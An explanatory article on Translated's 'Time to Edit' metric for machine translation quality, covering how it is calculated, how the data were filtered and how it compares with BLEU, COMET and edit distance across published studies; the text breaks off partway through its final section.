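# How Translated's "Time to Edit" metric measures machine translation quality

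## What Time to Edit is and how it is calculated

Time to Edit (TTE) measures machine translation quality as the average number of seconds per word that professional translators spend checking and correcting a machine's translation. A lower number means less work for the translator. Translated, a translation company in Rome that works with freelancers around the world, has tracked TTE since 2011. Its chief executive, Marco Trombetti, brought it wider attention at a machine translation conference in Orlando in 2022, where he presented data from over 2 billion edits showing that TTE had been falling.

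### Machine translation and the editing tool

Machine translation is the translation of text by software such as Google Translate. The output often contains errors, so a client who wants to publish it usually pays a professional to compare it with the original and fix it. Translators call this work post-editing. A post-editor may leave a sentence as it is, change one word, or retranslate it from scratch.

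Professionals mostly do this in a computer-assisted translation (CAT) tool. The tool splits a document into segments, usually one sentence each, and shows the original (the source text) beside the translation (the target text). It also searches a translation memory, which is a store of earlier human translations. If the memory holds a French translation of "My house is blue" and the new document contains "My house is red", the tool offers the old translation as a 75% match because three of the four words match. If the memory has nothing close enough, the tool can offer a machine translation instead.

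Translated collects its times in Matecat, a CAT tool that runs in a web browser. The name, short for Machine Translation Enhanced Computer Assisted Translation, first belonged to a research project that the European Commission funded from November 2011 to October 2014. *The MateCat Tool* (Federico, Bertoldi and colleagues, 2014) lists the four partners: Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento that led the project; the University of Edinburgh; the Université du Maine in Le Mans; and Translated. The partners were developing machine translation that learns from a translator's corrections. To find out whether it saved translators time, they built detailed logging into the tool. According to MateCat's one-page project summary, *Machine Translation Enhanced Computer Assisted Translation* (2012), the first version was still in development in May 2012, so any editing times Translated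 gathered in 2011 must have come from other software.

### From an open segment to a score

According to the user manual (MateCat, 2014), the translator clicks on a segment to open it, and the editing field fills with the first available suggestion. By default, Matecat ranks a machine translation as an 85% match, so it comes first unless the translation memory has a closer match. The translator reads the original and the suggestion, corrects any errors, and presses "Translated", which saves the segment to the memory and opens the next one.

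Federico and colleagues write that Matecat keeps a time for each segment and updates it whenever the translator opens and closes that segment. Translators often go back to a sentence after seeing what comes later in the document. Matecat's *Quality report*, a help page for users, explains that the tool adds together the times of all the visits. If a translator spends 20 seconds on a sentence and later returns for another 10, the total is 30 seconds.

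Because the clock starts before the first keystroke, the total includes reading and thinking as well as typing. Neither the 2014 paper nor the help page describes a pause for idle time, so the clock may well keep running while a translator looks up a term in another browser tab or answers the phone. Looking up a term is part of the job and belongs in the measurement, unlike a phone call, but the two can't be told apart from the elapsed time alone.

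The score for a segment is then a simple division:

**TTE of a segment = seconds spent on the segment ÷ number of words in its source text**

Dividing by the source word count gives every translator the same denominator, because translations vary in length between languages and between translators. For a 2013 trial of Matecat, *Project Adaptation for MT-Enhanced Computer Assisted Translation* (Cettolo, Bertoldi and Federico, 2013) reports 3,007 words in one English legal text and 3,421 in the Italian version. Dividing by the Italian count would have made the scores about 12% lower for the same work.

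### Averaging over many segments

One translator's score is a poor measure of machine translation quality because translators work at different speeds. In the trial by Cettolo and colleagues, four professional translators worked on the same English software text on the same day, with suggestions from the same engine. The fastest averaged 2.26 seconds per word and the slowest 4.77. Translated therefore averages over a very large number of segments. This reduces the effect of random differences between people and sentences, but it cannot remove the effect of a change that applies to all of them, such as a faster editing tool.

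There are two ways to average Time to Edit, and they give different results. Suppose a translator edits a 20-word segment in 30 seconds and a 5-word segment in 20 seconds. The first scores 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 seconds per word and the second 20 ÷ 5 = 4.0.

- The mean of the two scores is (1.5 + 4.0) ÷ 2 = 2.75.
- Total time over total words is (30 + 20) ÷ (20 + 5) = 2.0.

Averaging the scores gives every segment the same weight, regardless of length. Dividing total time by total words weights each segment by its word count, so the long segment counts four times as much as the short one.

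Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, the article in which the company explains the metric, suggests that the average is the mean of the segment scores, which would be 2.75 here. It defines TTE for a single segment and then describes the figure as "averaged over many text segments". But it also says the company tracks average TTE "per word in the source language", which fits 2.0 just as well, and it gives no formula for the average. Matecat's log includes a project-level figure, "Avg Secs per Word", which the manual explains as the average number of seconds needed to translate each word. That sounds more like total time divided by total words, but again there is no formula, and Translated may compute its published trend differently.

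### The 2012 field test

Researchers were timing post-editors sentence by sentence before Translated adopted its metric. In 2010 Plitt and Masselot published a productivity test in which twelve translators used a purpose-built workbench that recorded the editing time, number of editing sessions and keystrokes for each sentence. Two years later Federico, Cattelan and Trombetti, in *Measuring User Productivity in Machine Translation Enhanced Computer Assisted Translation*, reported a field test that timed post-editing under ordinary working conditions. Trombetti also presented the TTE trend in 2022.

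The three authors wanted a baseline for the tool they were about to build. They ran the test in SDL Trados Studio, a commercial CAT tool, with a plug-in that fetched suggestions from MyMemory, Translated's translation memory, and from Google Translate. Twelve professional translators took part (the project summary of May 2012 gives 16). Some translated from English into Italian and others into German, and each handled either legal texts from European tender documents or a software manual. They saw only translation memory matches for the first half of the documents, and machine translations as well for the second half. They worked on real projects at their usual workplaces, and they could ignore any suggestion and translate from scratch.

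The paper measured post-editing speed and post-editing effort. Speed was the number of words a translator processed per hour. This is the inverse of TTE, so 3 seconds per word equals 1,200 words per hour. Effort was the percentage of words in the suggestion that the translator changed.

The plug-in logged only the opening and the saving of each segment, which made for messy data. If a translator opened one segment, jumped to another and then came back, the two intervals overlapped and neither could be trusted. The authors discarded such segments, which cost them 18% of the words. They also dropped perfect translation memory matches (9%), since Trados fills those in by itself. Two cut-offs dealt with the remaining oddities:

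- Below 0.5 seconds per word (2% of the words), they assumed that the translator had saved the segment by accident, without reading it.
- Above 30 seconds per word (4.5%), they put the delay down to a pause, a distraction or a software error.

In total, they removed roughly 30% of the words and kept 92,658. They set both cut-offs by judgement, and the upper one is high enough to keep a ten-word sentence that a translator spent five minutes on.

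With machine translation available, the translators saved 27% of their time on average. Individual savings ranged from 4% to 52% and were statistically significant at the 1% level for ten of the twelve translators. Savings were largest for English to Italian legal text, at about 45%, and smallest for English to German software text, at about 15%. Slower translators benefited more than faster ones. Translators' rewriting fell by more than their time did. With only the translation memory, they changed between 75% and 81% of the words, depending on language and subject, and with machine translation they changed between 16% and 37%.

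The size of the time saving is uncertain because the half with machine translation always came second, so part of the gain may be practice with the material. Cettolo and colleagues raised the same worry about their own two-day trial. The 2012 test also did not check the quality of the finished text. The translators were producing drafts, and some accepted a suggestion once the meaning was right while others went on polishing the style. An editor who leaves more errors in will finish faster, so seconds per word are only comparable when the required standard stays the same. Federico and colleagues recognised this problem and planned quality checks for later tests.

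They also plotted editing time against segment length. For work with machine translation, the best-fitting line was about 3.6 seconds per word plus 4 seconds per segment. They attributed the fixed 4 seconds to small chores that come with every segment, such as moving the mouse to the word that needs correcting. Short segments therefore take longer per word, so the choice of average affects the score. On that line, a 5-word segment takes about 22 seconds, or 4.4 per word, and a 20-word segment takes about 75 seconds, or 3.8 per word. The mean of the two per-word times is 4.1 seconds, while total time divided by total words is 3.9, a difference of roughly 5%.

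That is a much smaller gap than in the invented example above, but it would widen as machine translation improved. If the time per word fell to 1.5 seconds and the fixed 4 seconds stayed the same, the two averages would be 2.0 and 1.8, about 10% apart. A shift towards shorter or longer sentences would also move the mean of the scores more than the total.

### How the name came into use

The 2012 paper already uses the term "time-to-edit", measured in seconds per word, to compare short and long segments. Mathur, Ruiz and Federico (2013) gave it a slightly different meaning in *Recommending Machine Translation Output to Translators by Estimating Translation Effort*. There, TTE is the time in seconds for the whole segment, and TTE divided by the segment's word count is called "time for word". They wanted a CAT tool to show a machine translation only when it was likely to save the translator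 time, so they had to predict how long a segment would take. Their data were 3,670 English to German segments from the field test, the work of four translators on the software texts.

Dividing by the number of words distinguishes segments that took the same total time. In two of their examples, one translator spent 66 seconds on a 22-word sentence about licence settings and 66 seconds on the five-word sentence "The other MLV gets selected". The first took 3.0 seconds per word and the second took 13.2.

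The five-word sentence also shows how noisy such data can be. Google's German version needed only one word moved, and the predicted editing time for the segment was about 19 seconds, but the log recorded 13.2 seconds per word, which still passed the 30-second cut-off. The translator may have been puzzling over what an MLV was, or may have left the desk. Mathur and colleagues could not tell which, because the 2012 set-up captured neither keystrokes nor the time actually spent working. In the final test, their predictions missed by 12 to 28 seconds per segment on average, depending on the translator. They blamed inconsistent behaviour by the translators as well as the limits of the recording.

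Later in 2013, Cettolo and colleagues went back to seconds per word, this time with data from Matecat. They defined TTE as the average time a translator takes to complete a segment, in seconds per word, which is essentially the definition Translated uses now. Matecat continued to use the term for the time spent on a whole segment. In the Editing Log it documented in 2014, that time is in the "Time-to-edit" column, and the figure that corresponds to Translated's TTE is in the "Secs/Word" column.

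## Which edits are counted and how the selection affects the average

Translated collected the edits for its 2022 trend during ordinary paid work, on texts ranging from literature to technical documents and speech transcripts. It collected far more edits than any laboratory test but averaged only some of them, and its choice of sentences affects both the level of the average and how it changes over time.

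### The translators and their engines

Translated gives the number of translators as 136,000. *The Great Gap*, Warner's feature for the trade magazine MultiLingual, gives 126,000. The lower figure is probably a slip, since Warner's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* and TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023) both give 136,000.

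The company picks a translator for each job with T-Rank, which holds data on over 500,000 freelancers and ranks them on more than 30 factors, including past quality, punctuality, availability and knowledge of the subject. Translated calls the 136,000 the "highest-performing" freelancers, but if they all came from this pool, they make up more than a quarter of it. They are also mostly newcomers, as a little over 3,000 translators took up the tool in 2014 in the first months after Translated moved all its production to it, according to MateCat's *Project Final Report*.

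Translators chose their own machine translation engine. In 2015 and 2016 they used Google's statistical system, which pieced translations together from phrases in earlier human translations. They then moved to Google's neural system. In 2018 Translated introduced ModernMT, its own neural engine, which learns from a translator's corrections during the job, and almost all the translators soon preferred it. Because translators switched when they liked, the average at any time may mix several engines. Translated thinks this is why TTE fell smoothly instead of dropping suddenly whenever a new type of engine arrived.

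Translators chose whether to use machine translation at all, as well as which engine to use. *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, a blog post by the company ModernMT, explains that they used machine translation only when it was useful. If they turned it off for texts that it handled badly, those texts never entered the data.

### The filters

Translated kept a sentence only if it met three conditions:

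- The translator had completed the job and delivered it at a high level of quality.
- The sentence had a machine translation and no match in the translation memory.
- The target language was English, French, German, Spanish, Italian or Portuguese, for which there is plenty of data and machine translation already works well.

It then removed:

- sentences that the translator did not edit;
- sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word;
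- adaptations from one variant of a language to another, such as British to American English;
- jobs for large customers, whose customised engines and translation memories give much lower times.

Translated does not disclose how many sentences each filter removed, or whether the 2 billion is the count before or after filtering. Federico and colleagues did publish such a breakdown for their 2012 field test.

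Some of the filters raise the average, which makes machine translation look worse. They exclude large customers' jobs, which would have lowered the average, and select sentences with no translation memory match, which ModernMT describes as the most difficult use case. The choice of languages lowers the average. It also leaves out translation into Chinese, although Warner lists Chinese among the languages to which the finding applies.

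The 10-second limit is stricter than the 30 seconds per word allowed in the 2012 test and the 25 that Matecat allows when it calculates post-editing effort. Translated excludes slower sentences because they suggest "interruptions and/or unusually high complexity". Excluding interruptions removes noise, but the limit can also exclude complex sentences that the engine got badly wrong, which the metric should capture.

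Translators can also work slowly without being interrupted. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) analysed production records from TranslateMedia, another translation company, whose software deletes any period of more than two minutes without activity. Even so, in the slowest quarter of English to Portuguese post-editing jobs, translators processed about 390 words per hour or fewer, an average of at least 9.2 seconds per word over a whole job. Many individual sentences in those jobs must have taken more than 10 seconds per word.

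A time limit can also change a comparison considerably. *Insights from Gathering MT Productivity Metrics at Scale* (Kirchner, 2020) compared two kinds of English-to-German suggestions that translators at Dell's suppliers edited. Machine translations took 76% longer to edit than translation memory matches of 75% to 84%, but 25% longer when Kirchner left out segments that had been open for more than a minute.

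The limit may hide some of the progress in Translated's data. Suppose a sentence takes 12 seconds per word to edit with an old engine and 8 with a new one. The old time is over the limit and is excluded, but the new time is counted and raises the average.

### Leaving out the sentences that needed no edit

Translated removed unedited sentences because, in its view, they "don't provide information about TTE". There is also a practical reason to remove them. In Dell's English to German data, translators left 1,890 machine-translated segments unchanged, 12% of the total. The tool recorded no time for 1,389 of these, and Kirchner concluded that the translators had approved them without looking. Counting those as zero seconds would have made the engine seem better than it was.

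But translators did open the other 501, which averaged 7 words and took 8 seconds to check. TTE is supposed to include time spent checking as well as correcting.

Leaving out unedited sentences can even make an improvement look like a decline. Translated does not discuss this possibility, and the numbers in this example are invented. Of ten sentences of equal length, two initially need no edit and take 1 second per word to check, four need edits that take 2 seconds per word, and four need edits that take 4. A better engine then gets the four 2-second sentences completely right, so they also take 1 second per word.

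| | Old engine | Better engine |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences at 1 second per word (no edit) | 2 | 6 |
| Sentences at 2 seconds per word | 4 | 0 |
| Sentences at 4 seconds per word | 4 | 4 |
| **Average of edited sentences only** | **3.0** | **4.0** |
| **Average of all ten sentences** | **2.6** | **2.2** |

The translator now finishes the ten sentences in 15% less time, yet the edited-only average has risen by a third because only the hardest sentences are left in it. The edited-only average can also overstate an improvement. If the new engine had instead reduced the time for the four hardest sentences from 4 seconds to 2, the edited-only average would have fallen from 3.0 to 2.0 and the full average from 2.6 to 1.8, a slightly smaller drop.

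How much this matters depends on what share of sentences go unedited and how fast that share grows. Translated has published neither figure. *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) found in an experiment with 18 translators that about 25% of Google's translations into Dutch and Italian were left unchanged, against 3% for Ukrainian and Vietnamese. If the share in Translated's six languages rose by even ten percentage points over the years, the two averages could have moved quite differently.

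The filter causes another problem, which Translated does not mention either. The company compares its machine average with one second per word, the time a professional needs to check a translation that requires no change. (Dell's 8 seconds for 7 words is close to that.) But Translated removed sentences that required no change from the machine sample. An edited sentence takes time to read and then more time to fix, so an average of only edited sentences will tend to stay above one second however good the engine gets. If an engine got 99 sentences out of 100 right, its TTE would depend entirely on the one it got wrong, and a perfect engine would have no TTE because no sentences would be counted. Translated's projection that TTE will fall to one second therefore compares edited sentences with sentences that needed no edits.

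### Changes in the tool and in the translators' work

Translated acknowledges that, besides machine translation, improvements to Matecat and changes in the quality that translators deliver could have changed TTE. It calls the influence of both on the long-term trend "negligible".

The tool's effect should be compared with the change in TTE, not with a typical TTE value, which is larger. The effect is argued to be of "a smaller order of magnitude" than a typical value. According to TNW, TTE fell from around 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds by January 2023, a drop of 1.5 seconds. If "a smaller order of magnitude" means about a tenth, the tool could account for 0.2 to 0.35 seconds, or 13% to 23% of the drop. Correcting for this would leave most of the decline but change the slope of the line, and any date that Translated reads off the line depends on that slope.

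Translated also points out that the time for perfect translations stayed stable. This is good evidence that reading a sentence and moving to the next did not get much faster. It is weaker evidence about editing, because a translator who changes nothing doesn't need the features that speed up changes, such as search-and-replace and keyboard shortcuts. These features can affect the recorded time. At Dell, Kirchner found 219 lightly edited segments with no recorded editing time, and traced this to search-and-replace. Translated also left unedited sentences out of the average as uninformative, which is hard to reconcile with using the time for perfect translations to defend that average.

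Translated measures quality by errors per thousand (EPT), the number of linguistic errors reviewers find in 1,000 translated words. Raw machine translation scores about 50, a top translator's review lowers this to around 10, and a second professional's review lowers it to 5. Matecat calculates its quality score by multiplying the error points by 1,000 and dividing by the number of words reviewed. In the help page's example, half an error point in 63 words gives 7.94. Users can change the error categories and the weight of each error, so scores from different years are comparable only if those settings stay the same.

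Translated reports that EPT has not changed significantly since the company began monitoring it. This is relevant evidence, because EPT should have risen if translators had got faster by leaving more errors in. However, Translated gives no yearly figures and does not specify whether it measured EPT before or after the second review. If it measured EPT afterward, a second reviewer could have corrected the extra errors of a hurried first translator, keeping the final score at 5 while TTE fell. The dataset also contains only jobs delivered at a high level of quality. If Translated measured EPT on those jobs, some of the stability comes from the selection.

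### Why two billion records do not settle the matter

The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations. Sentences edited by the same person are not independent, so it is safer to count translators than sentences. If translators' personal averages typically differed by about 1 second per word, the random error for 136,000 translators would be roughly 1 ÷ √136,000, or 0.003 seconds per word. For a single year with a tenth as many translators, it would still be only about 0.009 seconds per word.

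Even a very precise average, taken over two billion records, can change because the mix of material changes. Suppose that marketing texts take 4 seconds per word and software manuals take 2, and that each makes up half of the work. The average is 3.0 seconds per word. If manuals grow to three quarters of the work, the average falls to 2.5, even though the machine translation engine and the translators are the same.

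Dell's figures suggest that the kind of work matters. Translators there edited more words per hour when the content only had to be "good enough" than when it had to be high quality. Kirchner thought this might be due to simpler language, lower expectations or bigger jobs, in which translators have time to pick up speed. Dell's productivity also varied from month to month, which Kirchner took as a sign that machine translation quality was only one of several causes.

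Changes in the translators and engines can shift the average in the same way. T-Rank may have become better at sending medical texts to medical translators, and translators who do a lot of post-editing may get quicker at it. If the fastest translators were the first to adopt ModernMT, a simple comparison of engines would make ModernMT look better than it is. Translated's filters for language, locale adaptation and large customers deal with three obvious shifts of this kind, but they do not hold the subject, the difficulty of the text or the translator constant.

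### How other studies handled the problem

Terribile's study is the closest to Translated's because it also uses production data. It covers about 90 million words in 11 language pairs that 879 linguists translated or revised at TranslateMedia between January 2019 and mid-June 2021. They post-edited almost 24 million of those words and translated the rest without machine translation.

On average, post-editing was 66% faster in words per hour, but the difference ranged from 130% faster for English to French to 7% slower for English to Swedish. Terribile also found that outliers reversed the result for English to Polish. Post-editing was 18% faster across all jobs but 4% slower without the outliers, which she identified from the spread of the data instead of a fixed limit. Removing them left 89% of the post-editing jobs. The fastest outlier was a job done at 9,721 words per hour. The translator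 would have had to read both texts at close to the top of the normal range of reading speeds while changing about a fifth of the text.

Terribile could not control who translated what. TranslateMedia's managers and clients decided which texts were suitable for post-editing, so those texts may have been easier to translate. She acknowledges that the lack of an experimental design limits her results. Translated's data have the same weakness, but Terribile reports the number of jobs, words and linguists for each language pair, and gives results with and without outliers, so readers can see how much the selection affects the results.

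Sarti and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with three professional translators for each of six languages: Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. All 18 worked on the same 450 English sentences from Wikimedia sites such as Wikinews and Wikivoyage. For each document, one translator in each language translated from scratch, another corrected Google's version and the third corrected the output of mBART-50, an open-source engine. The roles changed from document to document, so no condition ended up with all the easy texts or all the fast translators.

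Sarti and colleagues then analysed the times with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the engine's effect while allowing each translator and each sentence its own baseline. This makes a slow translator or a difficult sentence less likely to make an engine look bad. Both engines saved a significant amount of time, and Google's saved more. With Google's output, the median speed was 28.7 words per minute for Dutch and 12.3 for Ukrainian, or about 2.1 and 4.9 seconds per word. An average over six well-served languages is therefore a poor guide to other languages. They acknowledge that some of the gap may come from differences between individual translators, since there were only three per language. They did not assess the quality of the finished translations.

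*On the Evaluation of Adaptive Machine Translation for Human Post-Editing* (Bentivogli, Bertoldi and colleagues, 2016) did check the finished translations. Its field test compared a static engine with one that adapts to corrections. Translated's freelancers made the same kind of change when they moved from Google to ModernMT. Sixteen professionals translated legal and software texts from English into Italian or French. Each post-edited the same document with both engines, so differences between people and texts don't affect the comparison, although translators may remember a text the second time.

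The adaptive engine reduced the amount of text changed during editing by up to 10.6%, a figure that is not directly comparable with a fall in TTE. As in the later experiment, Bentivogli and colleagues tested the result with mixed-effects models. Human evaluators judged the adaptive engine's suggestions to be better and found no significant difference between the finished translations. These evaluations are much stronger evidence against the "faster but sloppier" explanation than a statement that EPT was stable.

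Translated could borrow from these designs without giving up its scale. It could compare each long-term translator's editing times with their own earlier times on similar texts. It could also give the same set of texts to new groups of translators every year, which would keep the difficulty constant and ensure that nobody edits faster because they remember the texts.

Outsiders cannot calculate Translated's average with and without unedited sentences, because the company does not appear to have released any of the TTE records behind the trend. The 2022 article contains a chart and the list of filters, but no dataset or breakdown by language, and Translated's later explainer, *Time to Edit (TTE)*, gives no measurements. Matecat users can download quality reports for individual jobs, but not the company-wide data. Sarti and colleagues, by contrast, published their whole dataset, including the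 editing time, machine translation and final version of each sentence, so anyone can calculate both averages and compare them.

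## What editing time shows that BLEU, COMET and edit distance do not

Researchers rarely have access to paid translators' editing times, so most judge machine translation by automatic scores such as BLEU, COMET and edit distance. These scores compare texts, whereas TTE measures how long a translator spends editing. A translation can score well and still take a long time to fix, or score poorly and need no changes.

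### How the automatic scores work

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) compares a machine translation with at least one human translation of the same text, called the reference. It calculates the share of the machine's words that also appear in the reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares into a score from 0 to 100. Output shorter than the reference loses points, because otherwise an engine could score well by producing only a few words that are likely to appear in the reference.

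Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. A common version, Translation Edit Rate (TER), counts each inserted, deleted or replaced word and each moved block of words as one edit, then divides the total by the number of words in the reference translation. When the reference is a translator's corrected version of the same machine output, researchers call the score HTER (the H stands for "human"). An HTER of 10% means one edit for every ten words, so lower is better. Other versions count characters instead of words.

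COMET (Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Evaluation of Translation) uses the source text, the machine translation and the reference. A neural network turns each of the three into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, combines the lists and returns a single score. Its developers trained it on human quality ratings, so the score predicts how a person would rate the translation. A correct paraphrase that gets a low BLEU score can score better with COMET, but nobody can work out the COMET score by hand.

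### One wrong letter

Suppose two engines translate a ten-word safety warning into English, and the reference translation is "The pump is not safe to restart after the alarm". The first engine writes "now" instead of "not", which reverses the meaning. The second keeps the meaning but writes "reactivate" instead of "restart".

| Machine translation | BLEU | Words to change | Characters to change |
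|---|---|---|---|
| The pump is **now** safe to restart after the alarm | 66 | 1 of 10 | 1 |
| The pump is not safe to **reactivate** after the alarm | 66 | 1 of 10 | 6 |

Each version shares 9 of its 10 words with the reference, 7 of its 9 two-word sequences, 5 of its 8 three-word sequences and 3 of its 7 four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies these shares and takes the fourth root:

**(9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.66, or 66 out of 100**

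The dangerous error and the harmless synonym get the same BLEU score, and the dangerous error scores better on a character count. The BLEU score of 66 is for a single sentence, but researchers usually calculate BLEU over a whole test set. In a set of 1,000 sentences of this length that otherwise match their references exactly, the wrong letter would lower the score from 100 to 99.97.

Editing time can separate the two versions. A translator might read the second one, compare it with the source and approve it in 10 seconds, or 1 second per word. The first one reads just as smoothly, but the translator has to notice that it contradicts the source and may check the rest of the manual to make sure the source is right. If that takes 40 seconds, the score is 4 seconds per word for a one-letter correction. Translated's main argument against BLEU and edit distance is that a single-character mismatch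 can take considerable thought to understand and correct, and neither score reflects that.

### Errors that editors miss

The argument assumes that the translator finds the error. Suppose instead that they change "alarm" to "alert" to match the client's glossary, overlook "now" and move on after 12 seconds. The segment scores an excellent 1.2 seconds per word, but the client receives an instruction that could get someone hurt. HTER also misses the error, because it treats the translator's version as correct and counts one edit in ten words. A score based on an independent reference would at least reflect the wrong word, however slightly.

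In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested how often professionals miss such errors. They had a neural engine translate biomedical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian and Dutch, and planted 13 serious errors in the output. The six post-editors who worked without help in spotting errors, three for each language, corrected 44% of the planted ones. Three of the six restored a missing negation, and only one corrected a pair of swapped numbers.

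Other editors saw possible errors highlighted, and they corrected between 60% and 63% of the errors. One highlighting method marked the missing negation in both languages, but only two of the six editors who saw the mark fixed the sentence. The percentages are rough because there were so few errors and editors, but the results leave little doubt that experienced professionals can approve a fluent sentence that means the opposite of the source.

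Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between an editor's speed and how much the editor improved the translation, so fast editors are not necessarily careless. Because speed alone cannot identify the editors who miss errors, a TTE figure needs a separate check of the finished text, such as Translated's count of errors per thousand words.

Neural metrics can also miss errors and improvements. One of the highlighting methods used XCOMET, a relative of COMET that marks errors as well as scoring translations. XCOMET marked 62% of the planted errors. It also scored the edited biomedical texts barely higher than the raw machine translations, although professional reviewers saw large improvements.

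### Translated's claim and the independent evidence

Translated calls TTE "a much more reliable indicator of progress in MT quality" than BLEU or COMET, citing evidence gathered in over 20 years of business. It gives no correlation between TTE and any other measure, and no set of translations that it both timed and scored. ModernMT repeats the claim without adding data, and Translated does not appear to have published a comparison elsewhere.

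ModernMT fairly objects that automatic scores often come from test sets of only about 500 sentences, that they can change a lot from one test set to another, and that a fixed test is a poor measure of an engine that learns from corrections every day. Translated adds that automatic scores ignore the type of content, the translator's competence and the deadline. But all three can change TTE even when the machine translation stays the same, so this is as much a problem for TTE as an argument for it. ModernMT itself recommends that buyers choosing between two engines have people compare the translations blind, using the buyer's own texts.

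To find out which measure is more reliable, researchers need to check them against a separate judgement of quality. *Post-editing time as a measure of cognitive effort* (Koponen, Aziz and colleagues, 2012) used rankings that human judges had made at a 2011 workshop. The judges had ranked English to Spanish translations by eight systems, all from before neural translation and some of them rule-based. Eight editors then corrected 1,464 of these translations. The table shows how closely each measure reproduced the judges' ranking, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

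| Measure | Rank correlation with human judges |
|---|---|
| Total editing time | 0.95 |
| Seconds per word | 0.83 |
| HTER | 0.74 |
| Keystrokes | 0.67 |

This comparison is the best independent support for Translated's position, though it is old and small. Seconds per word, the nearest equivalent to TTE, did better than HTER, but only eight systems were ranked, and a few changes in their order could erase the difference. The comparison also left out BLEU, and it predates COMET, which did not exist until 2020.

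Koponen and colleagues also explained why time might be a better measure than HTER, which gives every edit the same weight even though some need more thought than others. On their scale of expected difficulty, a capitalization error is among the easiest to fix, a mistranslated idiom is harder, and a phrase in the wrong place is hardest.

BLEU can still predict editing time when the engines are similar. In *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) built nine statistical English-to-Spanish engines of the same design. They trained the best engine on 14.7 million sentences and each of the others on half as many as the one before, down to 57,000. Nine professionals then post-edited news texts, each working on about the same amount of output from every engine. For every additional BLEU point, editing time fell by 0.16 seconds per word, or 3% to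 4%. BLEU accounted for 83% of the variation between the engines' average times.

That figure comes from the engines they tested, whose BLEU scores ranged from about 25 to 30. Extending their line gives an editing time of zero at a BLEU score of around 55, which is impossible because the translator still has to read the text.

Other studies found weaker links. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) reports correlations of about 0.55 between automatic scores and editing time, which leaves some 70% of the variation in time unexplained. The scores correlated better with the amount of editing, at about 0.7. In *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019), scores that compared the machine translation with its corrected version tracked editing effort best, followed by human ratings and then by scores based on independent references. The best-performing scores can only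 be calculated after someone has corrected the translation.

For neural engines, *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) examined both the first edit and the review by a second person. Its results suggested that a better BLEU score might even go with a longer review, and that BLEU may not be a good guide to total effort.

In *Assessing MT with measures of PE effort*, Alvarez-Vidal and Oliver (2023) found that automatic scores disagreed with one another when they compared two neural English-to-Spanish engines, the commercial service DeepL and one they had trained themselves. Eighteen translation students post-edited a Guardian article about surgery on unborn babies. One group corrected DeepL's translation of the first half and the other engine's translation of the second, while the other group did the reverse. The effort figures below exclude outliers.

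| Measure | DeepL | Custom engine | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 38.2 | 40.9 | Custom |
| TER | 45.9% | 44.2% | Custom |
| COMET | 0.748 | 0.654 | DeepL |
| Keystrokes per word | 0.92 | 2.23 | DeepL |
| Seconds per word | 3.58 | 4.21 | DeepL |

BLEU and TER gave better scores to the engine whose output took the students more work to edit. This may be partly because the automatic test used text from the news site Global Voices, which was also in the custom engine's training data, while the students edited an article from another source. COMET gave a better score to the engine whose output needed less work, which is evidence against the claim that COMET is always unreliable.

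Time was the least decisive of the effort measures. Before outliers were removed, the students were faster with DeepL on one half of the article and slower on the other. When Alvarez-Vidal and Oliver drew 10,000 random samples from the edited segments, DeepL needed fewer keystrokes in 99.97% of them but less time in only 83%. Editing time varies so much that a small test may not show a difference between two engines, even when one clearly needs more correction. Translated's huge volume of edits helps with this problem.

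### How much depends on the editor

In the 2016 experiment, the average time per word ranged from 4.06 seconds for the best engine to 5.03 for the worst. Between translators it ranged from 2.86 to 6.36, a gap more than three times as wide. The slowest translator had a relatively low HTER of 39% but left the editing window over 100 times per text, probably to look things up. One of the fastest had an HTER of 50%, which means more work by edit distance, but took less than half the time.

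Moran, Saam and Lewis (2014), in *Towards desktop-based CAT tool instrumentation*, found the same thing in tests with 44 professionals working for Dell and Autodesk. They do not name the type of engine, but it was probably statistical, given the date. Two translators into Canadian French had about the same edit distance, but one's ratio of post-editing speed to speed when translating from scratch was twice the other's. When two translators worked into the same language on the same files, their speeds were only weakly correlated (0.19 at Dell and 0.29 at Autodesk).

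In Dell's original test, machine translation made the translators 5% faster. Two years later the gain was around 40%, which Moran and colleagues attribute to better machine translation and to the selection of translators who were good at post-editing. This matters for any long-term trend in editing time, because a company that keeps choosing quick post-editors will see its editing times fall even if its engine never improves.

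Edit distance depends on the editor too. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared translators with specialists in language technology and found that the specialists changed much more. The translators' HTER scores averaged 8, and the specialists' were more than 10 points higher. The translators may have changed less because they are more used to post-editing guidelines.

The 2025 experiment with planted errors gives the clearest recent estimate of how much editing time depends on the editor. It involved 42 professionals, 24 of whom did the timed editing. Translated recruited the Italian group, and its research centre, Imminent, funded the data collection. A statistical model that accounted for the editor and the sentence explained 93% of the variation in editing time. Without those two factors, it explained 41%, while still including the language, the type of text and the length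 of the translation.

The amount of editing also varied by language. Without highlights, the Italian editors changed 5% of the characters and the Dutch editors 14%, although reviewers had found similar numbers of errors in the raw translations. With highlights, the Italian editors changed more than twice as much, and the Dutch editors about a third less.

The effect of the interface's highlights on editing speed varied with the type of text. Sarti and colleagues compared editors' speeds with highlights and later without them. Of the editors who had worked with highlights, two-thirds were slower with them on biomedical texts, some taking twice as long, but two-thirds were faster with them on social media posts. A company that changes its editing tool therefore can't correct its old editing times by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

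### Choosing a measure

Companies often evaluate machine translation without timing the people who edit it. In *AI Post-Editing in Production*, Nunziatini and Speroni (2026) describe a test of five systems across ten languages at Welocalize, the translation company where they work. Two of the systems used a large language model to improve an existing translation, one starting from Google Translate and the other from Welocalize's usual mixture of machine translation and translation memory matches. Automatic metrics scored 71,262 segments, and 60 professional translators judged a sample of 6,618.

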